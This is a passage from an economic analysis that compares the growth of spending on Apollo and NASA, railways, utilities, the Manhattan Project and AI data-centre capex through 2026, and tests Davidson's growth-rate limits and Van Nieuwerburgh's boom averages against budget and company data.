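The delay between appropriation and payment was especially long for facilities. According to NASA (2023), appropriations for facilities peaked at $776 million in 1963. Payments peaked at $572 million in 1966, when Congress appropriated $60 million for them.

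NASA considers commitments the best measure of its activity because payments come much later. But payments are the closest match for the railway and utility figures, which record money that companies had already spent.

The agency and programme figures in the table are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1966 began in July 1965. The later NASA figures come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* and OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, and the Apollo figures come from Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*.

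| Fiscal year | NASA appropriated | NASA spent | Growth in NASA spending | Apollo committed | Growth in Apollo commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | 146 | – | – | – |
| 1960 | 524 | 401 | 176% | 57 | – |
| 1961 | 964 | 744 | 86% | 299 | 421% |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 1,257 | 69% | 881 | 194% |
| 1963 | 3,674 | 2,552 | 103% | 2,001 | 127% |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 4,171 | 63% | 3,173 | 59% |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 5,093 | 22% | 3,197 | 1% |
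| 1966 | 5,175 | 5,933 | 16% | 3,334 | 4% |
| 1967 | 4,968 | 5,426 | −9% | 3,375 | 1% |
| 1968 | 4,589 | 4,724 | −13% | 3,005 | −11% |
| 1969 | 3,991 | 4,252 | −10% | 2,454 | −18% |
| 1970 | 3,746 | 3,752 | −12% | 1,934 | −21% |
| 1971 | 3,311 | – | – | 1,112 | −42% |
| 1972 | 3,307 | – | – | 775 | −30% |
| 1973 | 3,406 | – | – | 180 | −77% |

The 176% increase in NASA's spending in 1960 is a poor guide to how fast spending can grow, because the agency opened three months into fiscal 1959 and took over projects from the armed forces during its first two years.

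Dreier, the Planetary Society's head of space policy, rebuilt Apollo's costs from the budget documents NASA sent to Congress each year. Each document reports what the agency actually committed two years earlier. He added the cost of launch sites, staff and tracking stations. His total of $25.8 billion is within 1.6% of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973.

An older table of Apollo's costs that is still in circulation would badly mislead a modeller. The version in American Spacecraft's *Appendix H* lists $1 million for 1961 and $617 million for 1963, whereas the figures in Dreier (2019), *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, rise less than sevenfold over those two years. Dreier points out that the older table omits all construction and shows no spending on the Saturn I before 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. The table also includes $108 million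 in 1962 for tests that NASA had requested but apparently never paid for in that form.

### How fast the budget grew

If growth is measured from fiscal 1961, the last budget year before the Moon decision took effect, the four available measures give similar averages.

| Measure | Peak year | Fastest annual growth | Average annual growth, 1961 to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA appropriations | 1965 | 101% (1963) | 53% |
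| NASA commitments | 1965 | 104% (1963) | 57% |
| NASA spending | 1966 | 103% (1963) | 51% |
| Apollo commitments | 1967 | 194% (1962) | 50% |

The surge lasted four to six years, depending on the measure. Apollo's average growth from start to peak is misleading because commitments rose tenfold by 1964 and then stayed almost flat for three years. Growth averaged 120% a year from 1961 to 1964, but only 50% a year from 1961 to 1967, when commitments peaked just 6% above their 1964 level. Adjusted for inflation, the peak was in 1966, the year the Planetary Society gives.

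### Why spending peaked before the landing

Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, the first month of fiscal 1970. Apollo's annual commitments had by then fallen 27% from their peak.

Much of this decline was a normal result of the order in which the work had to be done. NASA had to build test stands and launch pads before it could test and launch its rockets, and it had to design and test the rockets before it could fly a crew. In Dreier's figures, commitments for facilities peaked in 1964, for Saturn rockets in 1966, for spacecraft in 1967, and for operations and support in 1968. Facilities made up 28% of Apollo's cost in 1963 but less than 1% in 1966.

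These stages don't explain why the rest of NASA shrank too. NASA's commitments outside Apollo fell 34%, from about $2,300 million in 1965 to $1,515 million in 1968, while Apollo's fell only 6%. Part of the larger fall came from the end of Gemini, the two-person spacecraft programme that prepared for Apollo, but commitments outside both programmes still fell by about a quarter. If NASA's budget had been falling only because the Moon project was nearly finished, other programmes should have kept their funding or received the money Apollo no longer needed.

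Weaker political support is a better explanation. The White House made its largest request of the decade for fiscal 1964, $5,712 million, and Congress cut it by 10.7%. Later requests were all lower, and Congress cut the 1968 request by another 10%. That year it gave Apollo 98% of the requested amount but cut the request for Apollo Applications, the follow-on programme, by almost a third.

Military space programmes fared better than NASA. Between 1966 and 1970, NASA's space funding fell by 30%, while the Defense Department's space budget rose from about $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion in 1969, then returned to $1.7 billion in 1970. The government still thought space was important, but NASA had a weaker case for funding once the Moon landing was within reach. Its budget had also grown large enough to attract attention, reaching 5.3% of the federal budget in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's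 *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

### Engineers, contractors and Congress

In June 1960, NASA and its contractors employed about 10,800 scientists and engineers. Four years later they employed 81,200, an average rise of 66% a year. Most of the new people worked for contractors, whose share of the total rose from 68% to 85%. NASA could not have hired and trained that many people itself in four years. Its own technical staff grew less than fourfold, while its contractors' grew more than ninefold.

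The headcount also helps to separate price from quantity. Between 1960 and 1964, NASA's annual commitments grew tenfold and the number of scientists and engineers grew 7.5-fold, so growth in staff matched most of the growth in spending. From 1963 to 1966, commitments per scientist or engineer stayed between $58,000 and $64,000. This measure is crude, since the money also paid for buildings and hardware, but it doesn't suggest that NASA and its contractors were bidding up salaries quickly. It also doesn't measure how good the new recruits were.

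By 1964, Congress was probably limiting the programme's growth more than the supply of engineers was, though engineers must have become harder to find as the programme grew. If Congress had granted the full request for that year, appropriations would have risen by 55% instead of 39%. Growth in the technical workforce slowed after growth in funding did, from 78% in the year to June 1963 to 37% the next year and 6% the year after.

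A government that expands mainly by signing contracts can also easily reverse the expansion within a few years. Contractor employment on NASA work fell by 44% between 1965 and 1968, while the number of NASA employees hardly changed.

### Apollo's share of GDP

Published figures for Apollo's peak share of GDP range from 0.4% to 0.8%, mainly because some include all of NASA's spending. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, lists the "Apollo Program" in 1966 at 0.7% of GDP, or $59 billion in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices have risen about tenfold since then, so this is about $5.9 billion in 1966 dollars, which matches NASA's total spending that year. Apollo's own commitments were $3.3 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, the same share Levin and Maas give.

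Berg and Ho state that their 0.8% is for NASA. The difference between 0.7% and 0.8% probably comes from the period used for GDP. American GDP was about $744 billion in calendar 1965 and $815 billion in 1966. NASA's spending in fiscal 1966 was 0.73% of 1966 GDP, which rounds to 0.7%, and 0.76% of the average for the two years, which rounds to 0.8%. The average is a better match for fiscal 1966, which ran from July 1965 to June 1966.

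Berg and Ho's AI project would cost about half of their figure of $244 billion a year if it took the same share of GDP as Apollo. The cost would be roughly the same at the Manhattan Project's share. NASA's share of GDP never rose by much more than 0.2 percentage points in a year, which is close to the Manhattan Project's fastest rise.

### Testing the 36% ceiling

Davidson limits growth in hardware research to 35%, based partly on the *Takeoff speeds report*'s figure of 36% for space research from 1954 to 1966. The table compares the 36% figure with growth in NASA's spending over shorter periods, adjusted for inflation using the price factors in *Space Activities of the U.S. Government*.

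| Period | Instantaneous growth | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–66 (Davidson) | 36% | 43% |
| 1960–66 | 44% | 55% |
| 1961–64 | 56% | 75% |
| 1963 alone | 70% | 101% |

Real spending doubled in one year and grew more than fivefold over a three-year period, both faster than the twelve-year average. If NASA's spending is a fair guide to Davidson's series, almost 40% of the total growth came in those three years.

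Some of NASA's early growth came from taking over military projects, including the Saturn rocket. These transfers don't affect the combined funding of all federal space programmes, which grew at an instantaneous rate of 43% from 1961 to 1964, still above Davidson's limit.

Davidson's starting point is also odd, because NASA didn't exist in 1954. If spending rose 75-fold to reach the agency's 1966 level, it started at about $80 million in 1966 prices. His series probably begins with NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which received $101 million in fiscal 1959 and worked largely on aircraft. The early years in his average are therefore weak evidence of how fast a government can expand a research field it has decided to prioritize.

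The small base of space research is a good reason to discount its growth in the 1950s, but a less convincing reason to discount its growth in 1961–64. NASA's spending in 1961 was already 0.13% of American GDP. Chip research was smaller relative to the economy that funded it, since the $70 billion spent on it when Davidson was writing was about 0.08% of world output.

The argument is stronger when applied to hiring. If a chip researcher costs $300,000 a year including equipment, $70 billion pays for over 230,000 researchers. NASA and its contractors had 18,400 scientists and engineers in June 1961. Doubling the chip research workforce would require more than ten times as many suitable recruits as doubling NASA's. At 35% annual growth, that doubling would take a little over two years.

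The limit therefore seems reasonable for a decade of growth but too low for the first few years of a determined government effort. Three years at 35% would raise annual spending on chip research from $70 billion to $200 billion, whereas three years at NASA's 56% would raise it to nearly $380 billion.

### The wider expansion of federal research

Apollo came partway through a longer expansion of federal research. Davidson lists growth rates of 15% for American defence research and 17% for civilian research. Both were lower than Apollo's, but the growth lasted two or three times as long.

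The civilian figure is probably not independent of the space figure, because federal civilian research would normally include NASA. Averaging the two growth rates would then count Apollo twice. Civilian research grew about 15-fold between 1950 and 1966. If space made up almost none of it in 1950 and two thirds in 1966, which is plausible given how much NASA was spending, all other civilian research grew only fivefold, or about 10% a year.

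Defence research better supports Davidson's central estimate of 17% annual growth for chips, since it grew at almost that rate for twelve years without a Moon project. But his model allows 17% growth to continue for about twenty years, until hardware research reaches 3% of world output, or roughly $2.5 trillion a year. As a share of American GDP, NASA's spending peaked at about a quarter of that level, and Congress started cutting its appropriations within five years of the decision to go to the Moon.

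## AI spending since 2020

AI spending is still rising, so nobody knows when it will peak or how long the rise will last. But we can measure its growth so far in the same way as we do for earlier surges.

### Capital expenditure by year

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $97 billion in 2020 and $416 billion in 2025, and are forecast to spend $801 billion in 2026, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's totals in the Irish Times. The table's figures for 2021 to 2024 are approximate sums of what the five companies reported paying for property and equipment. The 2026 share of GDP assumes a US GDP of $32 trillion.

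| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Annual growth | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | – | 0.5% |
| 2021 | about 130 | 34% | 0.5% |
| 2022 | about 160 | 23% | 0.6% |
| 2023 | about 155 | −3% | 0.6% |
| 2024 | about 240 | 55% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 416 | 73% | 1.4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 801 | 93% | 2.5% |

AI spending grew by an average of 34% a year from 2020 to 2025, with a pause in 2023 and much faster growth afterwards. If the companies meet their forecasts for 2026, growth will average 73% a year from 2023 to 2026, or 55% as an instantaneous rate, and peak at 93%. Counting only completed years, the peak is 73%.

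AI spending probably kept growing during the 2023 pause. According to Epoch AI, data-centre revenue at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rose from $15.0 billion to $47.5 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024. The hyperscalers were presumably buying more AI hardware while cutting back on other things, as wartime governments converted car plants before building new ones. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew another 143% the following year, to $115.3 billion.

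Other counts give slightly different totals, probably because they include different companies. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) puts capex for the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025. That total also roughly doubles in 2026.

### Plans in autumn 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the third-quarter results and forecasts of the four biggest spenders. Amounts below are in billions of dollars, and the January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate.

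| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 30% | 140+ | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 84% | 640+ | 720–740 |

By the end of September the four companies had spent over $515 billion. If they only match their third-quarter spending in the fourth, they will spend about $725 billion for the year, so the forecasts look achievable. Oracle would then need to spend roughly $60–80 billion for the five companies to reach the forecast of $801 billion.

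Sources disagree about which year Microsoft's $170 billion covers. *微軟資本支出低於預期*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives the fiscal year ending in June 2027 in one passage and calendar 2027 in another. Fitzgerald gives 2026, which fits better. Microsoft spent $45 billion in July to September and expects to spend over $50 billion in October to December, with spending speeding up in the first half of 2027. That would take the fiscal year's total well past $170 billion.

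Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase, to over $300 billion according to 聯合新聞網. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion that year. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Either total would be a record, but growth would slow to 35–39% on Fitzgerald's estimate, and to 45% on Bank of America's if it covers the same five companies as the $801 billion.

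### What the totals mix together

The level of hyperscaler capex is hard to interpret as a measure of AI investment because it includes spending unrelated to AI (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). At Amazon, for example, the cloud division AWS accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion spent in the third quarter, and not all cloud equipment is for AI.

Epoch AI estimates AI investment in the United States by extending the 2015–22 trend in spending on computers and attributing any spending above that trend to AI. It then adds data-centre construction and networking equipment. This method would underestimate AI investment if companies have been cutting back on other computers to pay for AI.

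The totals are also worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If hyperscaler capex is split the same way, the US portion is about 1.8% of GDP in 2026, up 0.8 percentage points from 1.0% in 2025.

In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) use a narrower measure, American spending on data centres and their equipment, and put it at 0.5% of GDP. In January 2026 they cited forecasts that annual spending would be $100–225 billion higher within five years. The American share of the increase in hyperscaler capex in 2026 alone is about $277 billion, more than even the highest forecast for the five years. The two measures don't match exactly, but the forecasts were very likely too low.

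Most AI spending goes on equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for AI training costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. About 65% of Alphabet's technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking. Microsoft spent about 75% of its capex on short-lived assets such as chips, compared with 50% a year earlier.

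Some AI investment doesn't appear in hyperscaler capex. Hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres that outside investors own. The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of the $30 billion Hyperion project, which is financed with $27 billion of debt and which Meta will rent in stages from 2029. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

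If AI's share of hyperscaler capex is rising and companies are leasing more of their capacity, AI investment is growing faster than total hyperscaler capex.

### More chips or more expensive chips

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips companies have bought each quarter, what they paid, and how much computing capacity they got. It measures capacity in "H100-equivalents", based on how many operations per second a chip can perform compared with Nvidia's H100. The table adds up the estimates for Nvidia and Google, the only chip designers with data for all of 2023.

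| Annual growth in | 2023 to 2024 | First nine months of 2024 to first nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 192% | 80% |
| Number of chips | 161% | 27% |
| Average price of a chip | 12% | 41% |
| Power the chips can draw | 197% | 94% |
| Computing capacity | 215% | 209% |
| Price of a unit of capacity | −7% | −42% |

In 2024, spending grew almost entirely because buyers bought more chips. In 2025, they bought only 27% more chips but paid 41% more for each as they switched to newer models, so spending rose about 80%. Nvidia's B200 costs about $37,000, compared with $25,000 for an H100, and has two and a half times the computing capacity. Total computing capacity therefore kept tripling each year even as growth in the number of chips slowed sharply.

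The number of chips understates how much chip makers expanded production, because a B200 contains two large pieces of silicon and an H100 contains one. Power consumption is also a useful measure of physical growth, since developers need substations and cooling for every extra megawatt. The physical quantity of AI infrastructure probably grew between 27% and 94% in 2025.

Most of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The data also use the same price for a given model in every quarter, so the 41% is entirely due to the change in models, and the data can't show whether shortages made a given chip more expensive.

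Over a longer period, AI supercomputers have also grown through both more chips and better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Total performance grew 2.5-fold a year, hardware costs 1.9-fold and power needs 2.0-fold. The cost per chip therefore rose by about 19% a year (1.9 / 1.6).

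Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity can grow this quickly even when the number of chips barely rises. Epoch estimates that Google's main supplier shipped about 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, up from 780,000 a year earlier, but their total capacity was about 2.5 times as large.

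### Comparison with Davidson's 22%

Davidson's central estimate for growth in computing worldwide after wake-up is 22%, or 25% a year. The 27% growth in the number of AI chips in 2025 is close to this only by coincidence, because Davidson's estimate covers all computing, and AI chips can grow faster than the total by taking capacity from other products.

We can estimate how much total growth the AI boom has required so far. Buyers spent $32 billion on Nvidia's and Google's AI chips in 2023 and roughly $156 billion in 2025, if the last quarter of 2025 was like the third. Suppose the semiconductor industry took in $550 billion in 2023, Davidson's figure for its revenue, and sales of all other chips then stayed at $518 billion. The industry's revenue would have grown to $674 billion, or

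(674 / 550)^(1/2) − 1 = 11% a year

Spending on AI chips could therefore grow almost fivefold in two years while the industry grew at less than half of Davidson's 22% rate. The boom so far is compatible with that rate and with much lower ones.

Continued doubling of AI chip spending will be harder to reconcile with Davidson's central estimate of industry growth from now on. Doubling $156 billion in a year would expand the industry by 23% even if other sales didn't grow. For AI chip spending to keep doubling, the industry has to grow at least as fast as Davidson's estimate, makers of phones, cars and ordinary computers have to manage with fewer chips, or prices have to rise. With higher prices, revenue could grow by 23% with little extra output. Industry-wide figures for chip output, rather than AI capex, would be the best test of which is happening.

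A few years of data also can't show whether the industry could sustain such growth for the decade or more that Davidson's model requires. The comparison is relevant only if something like wake-up has already happened.

### The largest training runs

Davidson expected spending on the largest training run to grow at first by 164% a year, which is an instantaneous rate of 97%. Developers rarely publish what a run costs, so the best evidence comes from the machines they could use.

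According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents that month to 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June 2025. Doubling every seven months is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. If the price of a unit of capacity falls by 42% a year, as it did in 2025, the cost of the chips in the largest site grows by

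3.3 × 0.58 = 1.9 times a year

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the same factor of 1.9 for hardware costs, using earlier data. The exact agreement is partly luck, but both methods suggest instantaneous growth of about 64%, two thirds of Davidson's rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity at a single site has grown a little faster, doubling every ten months.

At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips in the largest site in February 2025 would have cost roughly $5 billion. If chips last four years, a three-month run on the whole site uses up a sixteenth of their value, or about $310 million. Servers, buildings, electricity and staff would add to this.

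These figures describe the capacity available at one site, not what any developer used. A company may train a model on part of a site or across several sites, and it may train for longer than three months. It also needs chips to serve customers. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's data centres have a capacity of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total sold worldwide at over 15 million. Even a training run that used all of OpenAI's chips would have used only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

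### Power and memory

Van Nieuwerburgh considers electricity the binding constraint in many places, because developers can need several years to get permits and a grid connection. When he wrote in March 2026, American data centres had about 50 gigawatts of capacity and developers were building another 36.

Late construction can hold back spending even when a company has the money. Microsoft expected to spend $50 billion in its third quarter but spent $45.2 billion because, it said, suppliers that rent it computing capacity had delivered some of it late.

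Memory is another bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a type of DRAM that feeds them data quickly, and Soto and colleagues say it is becoming a binding constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM and the largest share of its high-bandwidth memory. Microsoft expects higher memory and storage costs to contribute to its spending growth in the first half of 2027, and that part of the growth will buy no additional computing.

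### Cash and borrowing

Until recently, the hyperscalers could easily pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. The table shows how quickly this has changed for the five companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's count. Operating cash flow is calculated as capex plus each year's reported surplus, or minus the shortfall.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex ($ billion) | 97 | 416 | 801 |
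| Operating cash flow ($ billion) | 252 | 603 | 708 |
| Capex as a share of cash flow | 38% | 69% | 113% |

Cash flow grew by 17% in 2026, but capex grew more than five times as fast. Epoch AI fitted trends to quarterly data from mid-2023 to early 2026 and found that capex grew by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

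The companies' results for that quarter support this. After paying for capex, Amazon was short by $33.5 billion, Alphabet by $9.1 billion and Meta by $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta fell short earlier than Epoch's trends implied, though a European fine and a build-up of chip inventory contributed to Alphabet's shortfall.

The hyperscalers are running short of cash and now need outside investors, but they aren't forced to stop spending because they remain profitable and started with little debt. According to LaC News24, the five companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that loans to AI-related companies from private credit funds,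 which lend outside the banking system, have grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion.

Leases are an even larger commitment. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the hyperscalers have promised about $970 billion in lease payments, $660 billion of which doesn't appear on their balance sheets. Leasing can cost more than borrowing directly. The debt for Meta's Hyperion data center pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own debt.

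How much outside funding the companies need depends heavily on their revenue. Bank of America expects capex of $1,163 billion in 2027, which is $163 billion more than cash flow and implies cash flow of $1 trillion. If the forecast covers the same five companies, their cash flow would have to grow by 41% in a year. At Epoch's trend of 23%, it would reach only $871 billion, and the companies would need $292 billion from other sources.

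### The fall in share prices

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet lost a combined total of almost $900 billion in market value when investors reacted badly to third-quarter reports at the end of October 2026, according to Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times. Alphabet's shares fell 13%, partly because search growth had slowed, and Amazon's fell 7%. Microsoft's hardly moved, according to LaC News24. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two smaller companies that rent out AI chips, fell about 5% after Microsoft reported late deliveries. Investors had already begun to worry that rising interest rates would make borrowing too expensive for such companies.

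Those reports set off the fall, so they could hardly have included cuts to the companies' plans in response to it. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction for 2026 came from late deliveries, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. When an analyst asked about the cost of Amazon's expansion, its chief executive said, "We can fund this plan."

Existing contracts would also make a sudden cut difficult. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its 2026 capex, and has signed another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that haven't started yet. Like the British railway shareholders who still owed most of the price of their shares in 1845, it is committed to years of spending. Alphabet plans to give more detail on its 2027 capex with its fourth-quarter results, which should show whether the fall in its share price has affected its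 spending plans.

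## Growth rates and durations compared

Manhattan Project spending grew several times faster than British railway spending, but railway spending rose by about ten times as many percentage points of GDP each year. The table below compares the surges from first year to peak, with question marks next to weak figures.

| Surge | Starting share of GDP | Peak share | Years to peak | Peak growth | Average growth | Points of GDP added a year | After the peak |
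|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1833–39 | 0.2%? | 2% | 6 | 106% | 55% | 0.3 | −55% in 5 years |
| British railways, 1844–47 | 1.0% | 7.3% | 3 | 162%? | 106%? | 2.1 | −78% in 5 years |
| US railroads, 1869–72 | 1–2.5%? | 5%? | 3? | – | 26–71%? | 0.8–1.3? | building almost stopped |
| US electric utilities, 1904–24 | 0.5%? | 0.9% | 20 | 81% | 11% | 0.02 | −3% in 6 years |
| US electric utilities, 1921–24 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 3 | 81% | 43% | 0.2 | −3% in 6 years |
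| Manhattan Project, 1942–44 | under 0.05%? | 0.4% | 2 | 700–3,900%? | 324–849%? | 0.2 | −67% in 2 years? |
| NASA, 1961–66 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5 | 103% | 51% | 0.1 | −37% in 4 years |
| US telecoms, 1995–2000 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5 | – | 21% | 0.1 | collapse |
| Hyperscalers, 2023–26 | 0.6% | 2.5%? | 3 so far | 93%? | 73%? | 0.6? | not yet known |

Most of the weak figures rest on uncertain starting points. For American railroads, the starting share is an assumption, and the growth rate is for the share of GDP rather than for spending. The hyperscaler figures depend on a forecast for the last few months of 2026, and they divide worldwide spending by American GDP. If 72% of that spending goes to the United States, as Epoch AI's chip data suggest, American spending rises from about 0.4% to 1.8% of GDP, or 0.5 percentage points a year.

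The telecoms row covers the boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid fibre-optic cable for the internet traffic they expected. Publicly traded telecom companies increased their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. By 2002 customers were using less than 3% of the fibre.

Wartime munitions are missing because Davidson gives only their growth rates, which were 22–57% a year for most countries and up to 123% for the United States.

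### How the ranking changes

The Manhattan Project ranks first for growth and last for peak share. British railways in the 1840s rank near the top on every measure except duration. AI ranks third for average growth if we leave out the American railroads, but its fastest year of growth was slower than those of NASA and the British railways in the 1830s.

AI's ranking also depends on the starting year. Hyperscaler spending dipped in 2023, so growth measured from that year looks especially fast. Measured from 2020, it averages 42% a year, which is slower than NASA's. Wachter and Wachter put capex for five firms at $155 billion in 2022 and $755 billion in 2026, which is growth of 49% a year, almost the same as NASA's.

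The surges look much more alike if we ignore time and ask how much spending rose in total.

| Surge | Total rise in spending | Years |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1844–47 | 8.8-fold | 3 |
| NASA, 1961–66 | 8.0-fold | 5 |
| Hyperscalers, 2020–26 | 8.3-fold | 6 |
| US electric utilities, 1904–24 | 8.7-fold | 20 |

The similarity is partly coincidence, since different starting years would change every row. Davidson's central path, from $550 billion to $10 trillion, is an 18-fold rise. In the longer table, only spending on the Manhattan Project grew by that much, and it started from almost nothing.

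Fast growth didn't always lead to a fast fall. Investment in American utilities stayed near its peak for six years after a rapid three-year rise, while British railway investment started falling at once.

### Averages over many years

Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison of AI with earlier booms, the best known, uses average spending over many years. He has published several versions since March 2026. The table compares his averages with the single-year peaks that Tunguz lists.

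| Boom | March draft | Autumn version | Single-year peak (Tunguz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads | 2.4% (1865–90) | 2.24% (1870–90) | 6.0% |
| Electrification, 1905–25 | 1.1% | – | – |
| Interstate highways, 1956–73 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Telecoms, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| AI, 2025–32 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63%, later 3.2% | 1.6% (2024) |

AI ranks first by average spending but third by single-year peak. Neither ranking is a fair comparison, because the other booms are complete, while AI's average is a projection and its peak year may be yet to come. Tunguz's AI figure is also hard to reconcile with other data, because it implies spending of $500 billion in 2024, about twice what the five hyperscalers spent that year.

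Van Nieuwerburgh's projected average of 2.8% of GDP is larger than the average for the American railroad boom but smaller than its peak of 5–6%. An article from Columbia Business School, where he works, incorrectly describes the 2.8% as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak".

The calculation in the March draft is simple. Van Nieuwerburgh starts from announced and planned projects, which could add as much as 200 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States. At $8.2 billion for every 200 megawatts, this costs

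1,000 × $8.2 billion = $8.2 trillion

He spreads the total over eight years, or about $1 trillion a year, and assumes that nominal GDP grows by 5% a year, which gives 2.8% of GDP. The draft dates the new capacity to 2026–32, which is only seven years. Spreading the cost over those seven years would raise the share to about 3.1%.

In the autumn version, a draft dated 4 September for a Brookings conference, Van Nieuwerburgh keeps the same cost per unit, now stated as $41 billion a gigawatt, but adds spending through 2032 on projects that will be finished later. He expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts after that. The first group costs about $7.5 trillion (183 × $41 billion). His total is $10.3 trillion, so roughly $2.8 trillion seems to come from the later projects, a little under 60% of their full cost. The share of GDP therefore rose mainly because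 he added this unfinished work, even though he expects less capacity to open by 2032 than he did in March.

He revised the paper again in October. According to The Indian Express, the new total is about $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP. Both figures fell by about an eighth, so the lower share reflects lower projected spending rather than a larger economy.

The historical figures changed almost as much as the projection. Between March and autumn, the telecoms average rose by more than a third and the highway average fell by almost a third, although the years covered were the same. The new telecoms average probably uses a broader definition of telecoms spending, because a boom that peaked at 1.2% of GDP and then collapsed could hardly have averaged 1.1% over eight years. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that Van Nieuwerburgh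 told Brookings in October that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases. He also said that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, while his AI figure includes the chips.

### A projection against completed history

The railroad average includes the crash of 1873 and the lean years after it, and the telecoms average includes three years of bust, but the AI average covers eight years in which investors keep spending. For that investment to earn the expected return, the industry would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue in 2032, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year.

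Van Nieuwerburgh does allow for projects that fail. EconoTimes reports that he expects developers never to complete 227 gigawatts of planned capacity, which means they would finish about 57% of the total. Britain's railways provide a rough check. Companies added about 5,300 miles of line between 1843 and 1852, or 54% of the 9,800 miles that Parliament approved in 1844–48. But promoters also proposed many lines that Parliament never approved, so the completion rate for all announced lines was lower. If Van Nieuwerburgh's list includes projects at an equally early stage, 57% may be too high.

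The length of the period matters too. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) says that AI would be "the biggest sector-specific investment boom of all". That may be true of the American booms in Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison, but British railways were at least as large. From 1844 to 1851, their investment averaged

(1.0 + 2.4 + 5.2 + 7.3 + 5.7 + 4.2 + 2.5 + 1.8) / 8 = 3.8% of GDP

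This is slightly more than his highest projection for AI over the same number of years, even though the period includes four years of falling spending. Over twenty years the British average was only 2.4%, so comparing eight years of AI with twenty or more years of railroads favours AI.

AI spending would also have to rise well above its current level to reach his averages. If the American part of hyperscaler capex is 1.0% of GDP in 2025 and 1.8% in 2026, it would have to average about 4.4% of GDP from 2027 to 2032 to reach an eight-year average of 3.63%. An eight-year average of 3.2% would require 3.8% over the same six years. These required levels are somewhat too high, because he also counts data centres that other investors own and lease out.

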